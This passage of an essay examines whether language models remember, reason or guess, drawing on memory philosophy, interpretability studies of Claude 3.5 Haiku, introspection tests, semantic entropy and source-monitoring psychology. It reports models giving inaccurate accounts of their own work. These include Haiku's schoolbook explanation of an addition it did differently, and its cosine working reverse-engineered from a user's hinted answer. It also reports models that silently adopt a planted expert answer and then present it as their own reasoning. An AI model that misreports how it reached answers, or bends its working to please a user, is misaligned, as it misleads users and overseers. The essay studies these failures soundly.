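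Sant’Anna thinks that most of this dispute rests on the unargued assumption that if remembering requires a causal link, then remembering and imagining must be different kinds of state. He draws a comparison with perception. For someone to see a cat across the street, the cat has to cause their experience in the right way. On a widely held view, though, an accurate experience of a cat and a hallucination of one are still the same kind of mental state, because both present the world in the same way. Remembering could likewise require a causal link without being a different kind of state from imagining. He argues that whether they differ in kind depends on whether they involve the same attitude.

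The argument against the assumption is good, but the proposal about attitudes may not end the dispute. Michaelian already accepts the contrast Robins draws. But someone who pictures tomorrow's meeting to prepare for it also aims to get it right, so commitment to the facts separates memory from make-believe much better than it separates memory from expectation.

Camillo (2025), in *Interpreting continuism as a mechanistic thesis*, accepts that mental states can legitimately be sorted into kinds in several ways. He reads continuism as the claim that one mechanism underlies both memory and imagination, and argues that most objections to continuism don't count against that claim. There may therefore be several debates about continuism, and it may be right in some and wrong in others.

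Langland-Hassan tries to combine continuity with a causal condition. He starts from a view close to Martin and Deutscher's, that a representation is a memory of an event only if the person observed the event, represents it accurately enough, and the observation caused the representation in an appropriate way. But he allows traces to be props, which makes remembering a process rather like inference that draws on several kinds of information and cues, including traces. The observation can affect this process at more than one point. In the shop, for example, your images of the aisles may be years old, while something left over from today's visit determines which of them you combine and in what order.

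The theory needs something besides the trace to determine which event a person is remembering, and Langland-Hassan suggests that the person's intentions could help. The drawback is that the painter intended to invent a farmyard, so a theory that relies on intentions may have to count him as imagining it after all.

### A model that repeats a passage

Writers on AI have compared machine and human memory in other ways. *Memory, Consciousness and Large Language Model* (2024), for example, conjectures a "duality" between the memories of language models and Tulving's theory. The causal and simulation theories were not designed for machines, so the verdicts on the three cases below are extrapolations that the theorists have not endorsed.

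Suppose a user types the first line of a lighthouse keeper's diary entry about a storm, and a model continues it word for word from its training text. The model has memorized the entry, but it does not remember the storm, which it never observed. Similarly, a child can know a poem about a shipwreck by heart without having seen one.

The model might still remember the *text*. Its output is accurate, and training on the entry changed weights that now help produce that output. The weights also contain enough to produce every word, which is all that "structural analogue" requires on Sutton and Windhorst's reading. Only the second condition is in doubt, because it is unclear whether adjusting weights to fit a text counts as observing it.

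Another difficulty comes from Robins's argument that when a network stores memories as overlapping patterns of connections, no single memory leaves a lasting trace of its own whose influence we could later identify. She was writing about theories of human memory, but a language model is a clear example of such a network.

Researchers could try training a second copy of the model without the passage, which is impossible with a person. If the second model can't continue the entry, the passage made a difference. If it can, the result is inconclusive, because Martin and Deutscher count a cause as operative even when something else would have produced the same effect. With a much-quoted speech, there may be no answer to which of a thousand copies the model is repeating, as with the oatmeal. Langland-Hassan's theory fits this case best because it allows shared traces. On Michaelian's theory, the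 model isn't remembering, because nothing in it is trying to represent an episode from its own past.

*Schrodinger's Memory* (Wang and Li, 2024) argues that only a model's answer to a query can show whether it retains a memory. That is a reasonable approach for someone who can't read the weights. But on the causal theory, a correct answer doesn't show that whoever gave it remembers. Roger gave a perfect account of the magic show by luck, and Kent gave one of his accident from hearsay.

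### A model that reconstructs an event

Suppose no document in a model's training text fully describes a certain bridge collapse, but a rainfall table, an engineer's obituary and the minutes of a council meeting each record part of it. When asked what happened, the model writes a coherent and accurate account.

According to the causal theory, the model does not remember the collapse, because it did not observe the event. It is like the woman who learned about D-Day from films. Some parts of its account may come from particular documents, but the model has filled in others, such as the look of a river in flood, from many descriptions of other rivers.

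This mechanism is close to the one Michaelian describes, in which a system assembles a representation of an event from many sources. The process would have to be reliable to count as remembering, since one lucky success is no better than Roger's. But the bridge is not part of the model's past, and Michaelian requires at least that the rememberer was present at the event. Without that requirement, a historian who could reliably reconstruct the Battle of Waterloo would count as remembering it.

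If remembering and imagining differ in attitude, the account alone can't show which the model is doing, because it might produce the same paragraphs when asked for a short story about a bridge. Van Leeuwen's tests could help show whether the model believes the account, but belief isn't enough for memory, since a historian believes her account of Waterloo without remembering the battle.

### An agent that reads its own log

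Consider an agent that looks after a house. Last night it queried a door sensor, found the back door open, locked it and saved a note: "23:40, back door open, locked it." This morning, in a new session, it reads the note and tells the householder that it found the door open.

The agent's action led to the note, and the note led to the report, so the report is causally connected to the action in the same way as in Kent's case. The agent can report only what the note supplies, like the student with the formulae on his palm. If the note doesn't mention the kitchen light, the agent can't tell the householder whether it was on, even if last night's sensor data included it. Christoph Hoerl similarly distinguishes remembering an event from only knowing of it through a diary. If someone remembers the event, something other than the diary entry must ground her ability to represent it.

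A defender of the agent could appeal to the creatures with metal boxes. Andy Clark has argued that someone with early Alzheimer's disease might remember with a notebook if he uses it so automatically that he doesn't first consult it and then interpret what it says. An agent that opens a file and reads a sentence seems to fail that test. But the distinction between remembering and consulting a record is less clear for an agent than for a person, because the agent's information about the *current* session is also text in its context.

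Suppose the software had saved last night's entire context, including the sensor data, and restored it this morning. The same weights processing the same context produce practically the same activations, so the agent would be back in the state it was in at 23:40 and could answer the question about the light. This is much more like a metal box than a note on a palm. On the causal theory, whether an agent remembers or relearns may therefore depend on what its software saves.

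Restoring the text is still not enough, because a line that the model overlooks is a trace that doesn't affect its output. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) notes that models with long contexts may fail to retrieve information that is in them.

This agent can more easily count as remembering under the simulation theory. Michaelian accepts relearning as remembering, so even the brief note could be enough, provided the agent has something that counts as an episodic construction system and it works reliably. But an agent that has locked the door every night for a year could then "remember" any of those nights from the schedule alone, just as Langland-Hassan could remember tying his shoes.

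Engineers don't need to resolve all of this. Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that agents working over long periods need episodic memory because it helps animals learn from a single occasion and its particular context. A log may give an agent that ability whether or not anyone calls the result remembering.

### Whether a model has a past

All three cases face the objection that a model has no personal past to remember. One version concerns experience: Martin and Deutscher wrote about creatures to whom things happen, and training happens to a model only in the sense that weathering happens to a stone. If observing an event requires consciousness, and a machine has none, then better storage will not enable it to remember. In a looser sense of "observe", like the generalized attitudes that Chalmers allows even to a thermostat, the agent that registered an open door would count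 as having observed it. The model in the bridge case still would not count as an observer, because it registered only texts.

Another version of the problem concerns who is remembering. The same weights can serve thousands of conversations at once, and a developer can load one agent's log into two copies or into a different company's model. Philosophers have long argued about whether a memory could pass from one person to another, but for people the question is hypothetical. If an agent is whatever continues a particular log, the two copies share a past up to the moment of copying. If an agent is a particular set of weights, then a new model that reads the log after an upgrade is reading a record of another agent's past.

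This version is strongest against the lighthouse passage and the bridge, where no earlier episode could belong to the model on either definition. The house agent at least has a history, since some process queried the sensor and sent the command at 23:40. The householder can partly decide whether that process was this agent, but not whether the door was locked. A note that the door was locked would read the same if another program had written it by mistake.

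## Remembering, working out and guessing

Someone who says her back door bolts itself after thirty seconds may remember the figure, have worked it out from two times in a log, or be guessing. Any of these could give the right figure, but they go wrong in different ways. A remembered figure depends on how reliable its source was. A calculated one depends on the log and on her arithmetic, and a guess has no source or calculation to check.

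### What memory does for a belief

On the traditional view, memory can preserve a person's justification for a belief but can't create new justification. The philosopher Tyler Burge defends this view with the example of a long proof. Someone accepts a premise on the first page and uses it on the fifth, when she is no longer thinking about her reasons for it. If memory preserved the premise but not her justification for it, no long argument could justify its conclusion.

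Jennifer Lackey disputes the traditional view in *Memory as a generative epistemic source* (2005). That view implies that a person can know something through memory only if she first came to know it through another source, such as sight. In one of Lackey's counterexamples, which *Memory as an epistemically generative source* (2019) discusses, someone perceives a fact while her attention is elsewhere. Suppose a woman on a difficult phone call walks past an open window and sees it without forming any belief about it. That evening her husband asks whether any windows were open, and she recalls this one and believes for the first time that it was open. Her belief seems justified, and she formed it by remembering.

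Senor (2007), in *Preserving Preservationism*, replies that a defender of the traditional view can reasonably resist Lackey's examples. In this case, the defender could say that seeing the window already gave the woman a reason, which she used only later. That is plausible, but it means that memory can preserve a reason for a belief she had not yet formed. Wang and Michaelian, in *The Generationist Turn in the Epistemology of Memory*, report that the generative view has gradually become dominant.

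Forgotten evidence is a harder problem for the traditional view. Suppose two neighbours believe the thirty-second figure, one because he read it in the manual and the other because he read it on a forum full of mistakes, and neither remembers where he read it. If memory only preserves justification, the first neighbour is justified and the second is not, although neither could tell which of them is justified. If seeming to remember something is itself a reason to believe it, both have some justification, but the second neighbour has gained a reason just by forgetting how bad his source was.

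A language model is in the same position as the neighbours for nearly everything in its weights, because they don't record whether the figure came from the manual or the forum. On the traditional view, whether the model's answer is justified depends on documents that its user can't trace. On the generative view, an internal sign that the figure is familiar might help justify the answer, provided that figures with such signs are usually correct.

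### What makes a step an inference

One thought can lead to another without any inference. The sight of the alarm panel may remind the householder of her mother, who hated alarms. The philosopher Paul Boghossian proposes that a thinker who infers must take her premises to support her conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that. Philosophers call this the *taking condition*. It excludes the thought about her mother, but it also invites a regress. Suppose she reasons as follows:

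1. If the alarm is set, the back door is locked.
2. The alarm is set.
3. So the back door is locked.

If taking is a kind of belief, she also needs to believe a fourth claim, that claims 1 and 2 support claim 3. But if she draws her conclusion partly because of this fourth claim, it becomes another premise. She then has to believe that claims 1, 2 and 4 support claim 3, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll made the problem famous in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise.

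*Reasoning without regress* (2019) argues that recent solutions to the regress fail, including those that treat taking as a state other than belief. Boghossian doubts that unconscious processing solves it, at least for reasoning in which a person is aware, or can become aware, of why she moves from some beliefs to others. Wright (2012) agrees that unconscious processing doesn't help as long as the taking condition stands, and concludes that philosophers should drop the condition. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* also drops it, arguing that a thinker can infer without representing that her premises support anything. A less drastic proposal is that drawing the conclusion is itself the act of representing that the premises support it, so inference needs no earlier state that would start the regress.

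Anyone who drops the condition needs another way to separate inference from association. One natural option is to look at how the conclusion changes with the premises. If the householder learned that the alarm was set at her sister's house instead, she would draw the matching conclusion about her sister's door. An experimenter can test a machine for this pattern without deciding whether the machine "takes" its premises to support its conclusion. But if Boghossian is right about people, full reasoning also involves being able to say why one made the step, and a machine might show the pattern without that ability.

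### From Dallas to Austin

To recall a single fact, a model revises its activations for each token layer by layer. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) compares these activations to a row of sliders, each standing for some property. Components called attention heads move information between tokens, and another kind of component adjusts the sliders within a token. In the text "Michael Jordan plays", the model combines the two names at the token "Jordan", and a component there sets the sliders for basketball. An attention head then carries this information to the last token, where the model predicts the next word. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for inference steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

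The slider positions are hard to read in practice because one number usually helps to represent many properties. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a substitute for part of the network out of 30 million *features*. Most features are inactive at any moment, and many respond to a recognizable idea such as Texas. The researchers traced which features influenced which others on the way to an answer. Because the substitute is only approximate, they checked their account by weakening or strengthening features in the original model.

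Researchers gave Haiku the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but those for naming a capital stayed much the same. When they suppressed the features for "capital", the Texas features stayed much the same, and the model continued with something other than a capital.

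The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Association doesn't explain why the conclusion changed to fit the new intermediate premise. They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step one. So the model partly worked out the answer and partly recalled it, and each step of working it out was also a recall.

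Models join facts like this much less reliably than the example suggests. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested three large models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with their written reasoning switched off. When the prompt gave the necessary facts under invented names, the models joined up to three of them correctly at least 94 per cent of the time. When the models had to use facts from their weights, they joined two correctly in only 37 to 64 per cent of cases, and four or more in at most 12 per cent, even though they knew each fact separately.

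A correct answer to a two-step question also doesn't show that the model took two steps. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) followed a model through training and found that the final answer became probable before the model clearly represented the intermediate item. At that stage, the model had memorized the answer to the whole question. Later in training, it did use the intermediate item. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that the later items in a chain are often easier to read from a model's activations than the earlier ones, even in the first layers. It compares this early signal to a person's intuition, which can influence an answer without being part of the reasoning. "Dallas, then Texas, then Austin" is a good description of one route to one answer, but it doesn't describe how models answer such questions in general.

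### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the size of the answer, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. Another group worked out the last digit, using what amounts to a memorized table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The two results together gave 95.

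When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features, with no sign of the schoolbook method. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but learned to add separately, through adjustments to its weights that no text describes.

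Other work complicates the contrast between the real method and the reported one. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a dispute between studies that find components specialized for carrying and studies that find only a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each cover a few cases. *MIB* (2025) shows how easily such a study can go wrong. The researchers searched a model for an internal variable recording whether to carry the one, and at first they seemed to have found it in the middle layers. But in those test problems the carry always matched the tens digit of the answer. When they used random problems, in which the two didn't always match, the search failed completely, so they had probably found the tens digit instead.

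Haiku's explanation may also be less of a mistake than it looks. "How did you get that?" can be a request for a method that gives 95, and Haiku gave a correct one. A person who knows at once that 6 and 9 make 15 might give the same explanation. But as far as the researchers could see, Haiku's explanation was wrong about what caused the answer, and the user can't notice this because the answer and the method are both correct.

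The mismatch was more worrying in a harder calculation, where the model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by five. The user mentioned having worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, since 4 divided by five is 0.8. Its written working nevertheless presented the cosine as support for the final answer. This reverses the order in Boghossian's condition, which requires a thinker to draw her conclusion because of her premises. In another version, without the hint, the researchers could find no calculation, and the model appeared to guess. The written steps did match the internal ones on a simpler problem, the square root of 0.64.

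### Recognizing a name

Haiku has some internal machinery for declining to guess. When asked in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologized and said that it could find no record of him. When Lindsey and colleagues had it continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, it answered "Pickleball". A language model that continues text would normally name a sport after those words, so something about the chat must prevent it from guessing.

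"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default in any chat. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features that respond to people and topics it has learned about suppress the "can't answer" features, and it says "Basketball". So the model says that it doesn't know by default, unless a signal of familiarity stops it.

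The researchers produced both kinds of error on purpose. When they activated the familiarity features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, it sometimes answered with words such as "Underspecified".

The same error happens without any intervention. The researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. His name had activated some of the familiarity features, though less strongly than Jordan's. This weakened the "can't answer" features, and the model produced a plausible title. When the researchers suppressed the familiarity features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's less famous authors.

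In this case the model recognized the person but had no reliable record of the particular fact. People seem to have a safeguard at this point. According to *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), a feeling of knowing first determines whether people search their memory. If they find a candidate answer, a separate judgment of confidence determines whether they give it or keep looking. Haiku's familiarity features do something like the first job. We would expect an answer like the Karpathy one if nothing did the second job well enough. The 2026 study adds the second check outside the model, by asking for a judgment before each attempt and another after it.

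Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit is only a partial explanation. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many interventions had to be far stronger than anything that occurs naturally. They say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. The examples are therefore good evidence that such mechanisms exist in this model, but weak evidence of how often they produce its answers.

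### A direction for recall and reasoning

Tracing features one prompt at a time is slow, so other researchers have looked for a single internal measure that separates recall from reasoning. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, collected questions that call mainly for reasoning, such as "What is the answer of (5+2)*3?", and questions that call mainly for memory, such as one about the capital of the USA. They recorded the activations **h** at the end of each question, before the model began to answer, and subtracted one average from the other:

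**r** = (average **h** for reasoning questions) − (average **h** for memory questions)

The result, **r**, is a direction in the space of activations. In four families of small models, with 7 to 9 billion weights each, reasoning questions lay towards one end and memory questions towards the other, in both English and Chinese. Programming tasks, which need both reasoning and memory, fell near the middle.

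They then pushed the activations along the direction while the models answered. On reasoning questions from a broad exam-style test, a push towards reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 24.2 to 33.5 per cent. On memory questions from the same test, a push towards recall raised it from 41.1 to 48.3 per cent. Most other gains were smaller, and in a few cases there was none. When asked how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times higher, the model at first divided the speed by four. After a push towards recall, it correctly answered that the speed doesn't depend on the frequency.

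However, the direction may only show what kind of question the model has received, not how the model answers it. The researchers labelled the questions rather than the answers, and for the broad test they had another model, GPT-4o, score how much reasoning each question required. But one person can recall that 17 times 6 is 102 while another works it out, and a model that has seen a reasoning problem in training may remember the solution.

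Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested how much the wording of the questions might explain. In a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, a single direction separated 200 mathematics problems from 200 factual questions with 99.75 per cent accuracy. But a classifier that used only the questions' vocabulary, without any activations, scored 96 per cent. Mathematics problems and trivia questions use different words, and that is enough to explain most of the separation. Hong and colleagues' results with pushes are harder to explain by vocabulary, so they are better evidence that the direction has something to do with how models answer.

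Nabi also compared the model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions. A direction fitted to the new version separated the questions just as well, but it differed substantially from the old one. The average cosine between them was 0.45, where 1 would mean no change. Anyone using such a direction to measure recall would have to recalibrate it after every round of training.

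A simpler approach is to change the question and see if the answer changes too. As *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains, a model that has worked out the answer to an arithmetic problem should give a different answer when the numbers change and the same answer when only the wording does. A model that has memorized the solution may do the reverse. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) used altered riddles to test nine models. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve an altered version where the old answer no longer applied. This method directly tests how a model reaches its answer, but it works only for questions that someone can alter, and it requires asking the model again.

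### Asking a model how it reached an answer

It would be much easier to ask the model whether it remembered an answer, worked it out or guessed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets conditions for counting a model's reply as introspection, and *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) lists them under four names.

- *Accuracy*: the report describes the model's internal state correctly.
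- *Grounding*: the report depends on that state, so that it would change if the state changed.
- *Internality*: the model doesn't just infer the report from text it has already written.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the report comes from a representation of the state itself, and doesn't simply put the state's content into words.

Haiku's account of how it does addition fails the accuracy criterion. The internality criterion is stricter than most users need. A model that says "I worked it out" because its context contains two pages of working isn't introspecting, but its report is true and useful if that working produced the answer.

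Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested grounding by introducing a known cause for models' answers. Before each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions, he inserted a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular answer, which was always wrong. In three small models, this raised the rate of choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22 per cent. He then asked the models why they had chosen it. Three of the four models mentioned the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of their explanations, and the fourth did so in 6.4 per cent. So the models had adopted the expert's answer and presented it as something they had worked out themselves.

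An explanation can depend on something it never mentions, so the omission doesn't prove that the models had no access to the cause. To look for such a dependence, Eftekharizadeh searched the activations for a direction that recorded which answer the expert had named. In the most promising case he found a very accurate one, and altering it changed what the model was inclined to say in its explanation. But altering a meaningless direction, fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, produced 61 to 76 per cent of that effect. Without this control, the result would have looked like good evidence that the explanation drew on the real cause. One model passed the test on one measure, but the edits it received differed in size from those in the control. He concludes that causal access is "not established", which is weaker than saying that the models lack it.

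Other tests of self-knowledge give mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes two of them. In one, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that the first had some information an observer lacked. But when researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a similar result for models' descriptions of themselves. A model's descriptions were very consistent from one occasion to the next, but they fitted other models about as well as they fitted the model itself.

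*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It tested whether a model's explanation of its answer to a question helps other models predict what it would do in altered versions of that question. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that were wrong without them. This shows that explanations carry information about how a model decides, but not that the model got this information by inspecting itself, since a good general theory of how such models behave could also make its explanations useful.

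Training may improve models' self-reports. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites evidence that a model needs less data to learn to explain itself than to explain another model. It also proposes testing whether a decision and the report of it share an internal computation, regardless of how the report is worded. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that some failures of self-report may reflect how models are currently trained and questioned rather than a permanent limit.

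Recall and reasoning may need different tests, however. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that a person can often sense at once whether she knows a fact, but may discover whether she can solve a problem only by trying. In that study, training models to judge what they could recall also improved their judgments on a set of science questions that need some reasoning. Those judgments were about whether the models could answer, not how they reached their answers. To test directly whether a model knows how it reached an answer, an experimenter could use answers whose route is already established, like the one through Texas, and ask the model whether it remembered the answer or worked it out.

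### Semantic entropy

When a model guesses, nothing fixes its answer, so the answer tends to change if the model is asked again. An outsider can measure this change without looking inside the model or trusting its account. *Semantic entropy* measures how much the answers vary in meaning. Kuhn and colleagues introduced the measure in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it in a 2024 paper that made it a standard point of comparison.

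The method starts by asking the model the same question several times, with the software picking tokens at random according to their probabilities. A second model then sorts the answers by meaning. It puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" go together, to use an example from *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025). If *p*<sub>*c*</sub> is the share of answers in group *c*, the semantic entropy is

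*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>*c*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*c*</sub>

where Σ means adding up over all the groups and ln is the natural logarithm, which gives a result in units called nats. If ten answers fall into groups of 4, 3 and 3, the sum is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 1.09.

| How ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| All ten agree | 0 |
| Nine agree, one differs | 0.33 |
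| Groups of 4, 3 and 3 | 1.09 |
| All ten differ | 2.30 |

Some versions, including the one in *OpenHalDet* (2026), weight each answer by the probability the model gave it instead of just counting answers. Either way, sorting the answers by meaning is the important step, because without it ten ways of saying "Paris" would look like ten different answers.

According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Farquhar and colleagues aimed the method at a subset of hallucinations, which they called "confabulations". These are arbitrary errors, such as naming a different sport for Michael Batkin on each attempt. Psychologists instead use the word for a made-up account that a person sincerely presents as memory or knowledge.

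Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation the method needs or to add to it. Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as giving one, and *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) criticizes this whole family of detectors for that. *Semantic entropy probes*, also from 2024, avoid most of the extra computation by estimating the entropy from a model's activations, and newer probes check long answers in a similar way. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the entropy to single claims by drawing 25 answers and counting how many support the claim, contradict it or do neither.

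*BEACON* (2026) combines semantic entropy with 30 other measures, such as whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded. A detector's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound answer, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On the paper's benchmark, semantic entropy alone scored 0.595, while the best run of the combined detector scored 0.825. One benchmark from researchers promoting a rival method can't establish how good semantic entropy is, but 0.595 is low enough to rule out relying on it alone.

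Its main weakness is that the formula uses only the model's own answers, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, the same as one that is always right. Slocum and colleagues' model, which had learned from invented documents that cakes bake at 450°F, would presumably pass easily. Models can also be confidently wrong when they have the right answer stored. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a 2025 study in which models did this even on simple factual questions.

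A measure of how much a model's answers vary can also be high when the model isn't guessing. If someone asks for one paper by a researcher who has written fifty, ten correct answers may all differ. A model that reasons through a long problem may make a mistake at a different step each time and so reach different answers.

Semantic entropy also does not distinguish remembering from working out. A model that has memorized "Austin" and a model that infers it from Texas will both output "Austin" ten times out of ten. The difference appears only when a premise changes, as when Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California.

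## Telling where an idea came from

Lindsey and colleagues could work out how a model had reached an answer because they could look inside it and change what they found. But someone who wonders whether they took their pill this morning, or only thought about taking it, has to judge from whatever comes to mind. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) gives the best-known account of how people make such judgements, and uses it to discuss eyewitness testimony, unintended plagiarism and how people come to take fiction as fact.

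### Memories without labels

On this account, memories mostly carry no label giving their source, so people infer it from a memory's features. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) lists such features, including details of place and time, sensory qualities such as colour or pitch, meaning and emotion, and traces of the mental work that went into the thought. For example, someone who remembers a news story with sounds but no pictures may conclude that she heard it on the radio.

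Reality monitoring means distinguishing what came from outside from what one produced oneself. It works because memories of outside events typically contain more sensory detail, while memories of one's own thoughts contain more traces of mental work, as *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring* explains. If the woman recalls the taste of the pill, she probably took it, but if she recalls only telling herself not to forget it, she may not have.

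These differences hold only on average, so people mistake some thoughts for real events. In an earlier experiment by Johnson and two colleagues, volunteers heard a speaker say some words and imagined others. They were more likely to claim later that they had heard an imagined word if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice rather than their own.

People also use general knowledge to judge where an idea came from. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of a reader who remembers a political claim but not where she saw it. She may attribute it to a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. This works as long as newspapers print what people expect of them. Because she can make this guess without remembering reading the claim, mathematical models of source judgments represent remembering a source and guessing it as separate processes. People can also check a doubtful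 memory against other evidence, such as a train ticket that supports it or a companion's conflicting account of the day.

Garrison and colleagues measured source errors in 45 volunteers, using 288 familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". The volunteers either saw or heard the whole pair, or got only "Laurel and" and had to supply "Hardy" themselves. Either way, they then said the pair aloud or silently. In a test after each block, they were given the first word of a pair and had to decide whether they had perceived the second word, imagined it or never met the pair.

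A person can remember a word well and still be wrong about where it came from. The volunteers recognized the pairs they had completed themselves better than the pairs they had received whole (89.8 against 82.8 per cent). But when they got the source wrong, they more often took imagined words for perceived ones than the reverse. They had the most trouble identifying imagined words as imagined when they heard the pairs through headphones, presumably because imagining "Hardy" is more like hearing it than reading it.

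Psychologists have found the same tendency in many other studies and call it an externalization bias. One possible reason is that people expect to remember producing a word, so when they don't remember the effort, they conclude that somebody else supplied it. Johnson's group named this the "it had to be you" effect.

### Words that were never on the list

People can also think a word came from the outside world when nobody supplied it. Roediger and McDermott (1995) showed this in *Creating False Memories*, using a method that the psychologist James Deese published in 1959. Volunteers studied lists of 12 words that were all associated with one missing word. For example, one list included "bed", "rest" and "awake", but not "sleep". Immediately afterwards, the volunteers wrote down the words they could remember, and they included the missing word 40 per cent of the time.

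In a second experiment with more lists, the rate was 55 per cent. On a later recognition test, the volunteers accepted the missing words about as often as words they had studied. Nobody had misled or pressured them, and the delay before recall was short.

According to the source-monitoring account, "sleep" comes to mind while a person studies the list or tries to recall it. It comes so easily that it leaves little trace of mental work, so she takes it for one of the listed words. An alternative explanation is that people store the gist of the list separately from the words, and "sleep" matches the gist. The two explanations are hard to separate because both predict that stronger associations will produce more false recall.

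*Critical lure source details are "correctly" attributed* describes an experiment that favours the monitoring account. When participants focused on what distinguished each word, they recognized more of the words they had studied and accepted fewer of the missing ones. Attention to individual words gives people details to look for later, which the missing words lack. But it probably also draws attention away from the theme, so the gist account can explain part of the result.

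The same article's title indicates that people also assign the missing word to a list it is related to. If a man had read one list aloud and a woman another, a listener might recall which of them said "sleep", though neither did. The listener would have inferred the speaker from the list's theme, as the newspaper reader infers her source from the politics. The detail would still sound like good evidence that the listener had heard the word.

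### Perky's wall

The same problem arises with what a person seems to be seeing now. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* notes that psychologists call telling real from imagined in perception *reality testing*. In 1910, Mary Cheves West Perky asked volunteers to imagine objects at a place on a wall, and secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there. None of them noticed the pictures. She recorded the comment "if I hadn't known I was imagining, I would have thought it real".

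This suggests that people use their intentions to judge where an image came from. The participants were trying to imagine a banana, so when one appeared, they assumed they had imagined it. The difficulty for this explanation is that images often come to mind without our intending them to, and people still rarely mistake them for things in the room.

Another possible guide is strength, since imagined sights are usually fainter than real ones. Hume's theory of belief relied on something similar, but his critic Thomas Reid found it nonsensical to treat sensation, memory, belief and imagination as degrees of liveliness in one idea. *Imagery* also rejects vividness as the only criterion. People can vividly imagine impossible objects, and they can often move an image around by thought alone, which they can't do with a real object. The article therefore uses "strength" for a combination of vividness,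 plausibility, controllability and anything else that helps tell imagined sights from real ones.

In some later experiments, imagining something made real stimuli harder to detect, particularly when the imagined and real stimuli involved the same sense. In others, it could help. The results conflict partly because Perky's trick works only once on each volunteer, who starts looking for a picture after learning that one might really appear.

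### One signal and a threshold

In several recent experiments, people looked for gratings, which are striped patches that emerge slowly from flickering visual noise. *Mistaking imagination for reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues, 2021) found that people who imagined a grating while looking for the same one became more likely to report that it was there. *Imagery adds stimulus-specific sensory evidence to perceptual detection* (Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming, 2022) found this effect only when the imagined grating matched the real one, not when people imagined one at right angles to it or imagined nothing. Imagining therefore doesn't simply make people more inclined to say yes.

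These volunteers knew that gratings might appear. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided this by giving each person only one critical trial. About 270 people took part online, imagining a grating while watching noise and rating how vivid it was. On the last trial, a real grating gradually appeared without warning until it was just about detectable. It either matched the imagined one or lay at right angles to it. Dijkstra and Fleming then asked participants whether they had seen something real or only imagined it.

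They compared three possibilities. If the brain keeps imagery and perception separate, it should make no difference whether the two gratings match. If it discounts whatever it intended to imagine, as Perky's result suggests, a matching grating should seem real less often. The remaining possibility is that the brain adds imagery and input into a single signal, and treats the result as real if it is strong enough. In symbols, with *i* for the strength of the imagery, *p* for the strength of the input and θ for the threshold, a person judges that something is there when

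*i* + *p* > θ

Suppose the threshold is 1.0. The numbers below are only for illustration.

| Imagery | Stimulus | Sum | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
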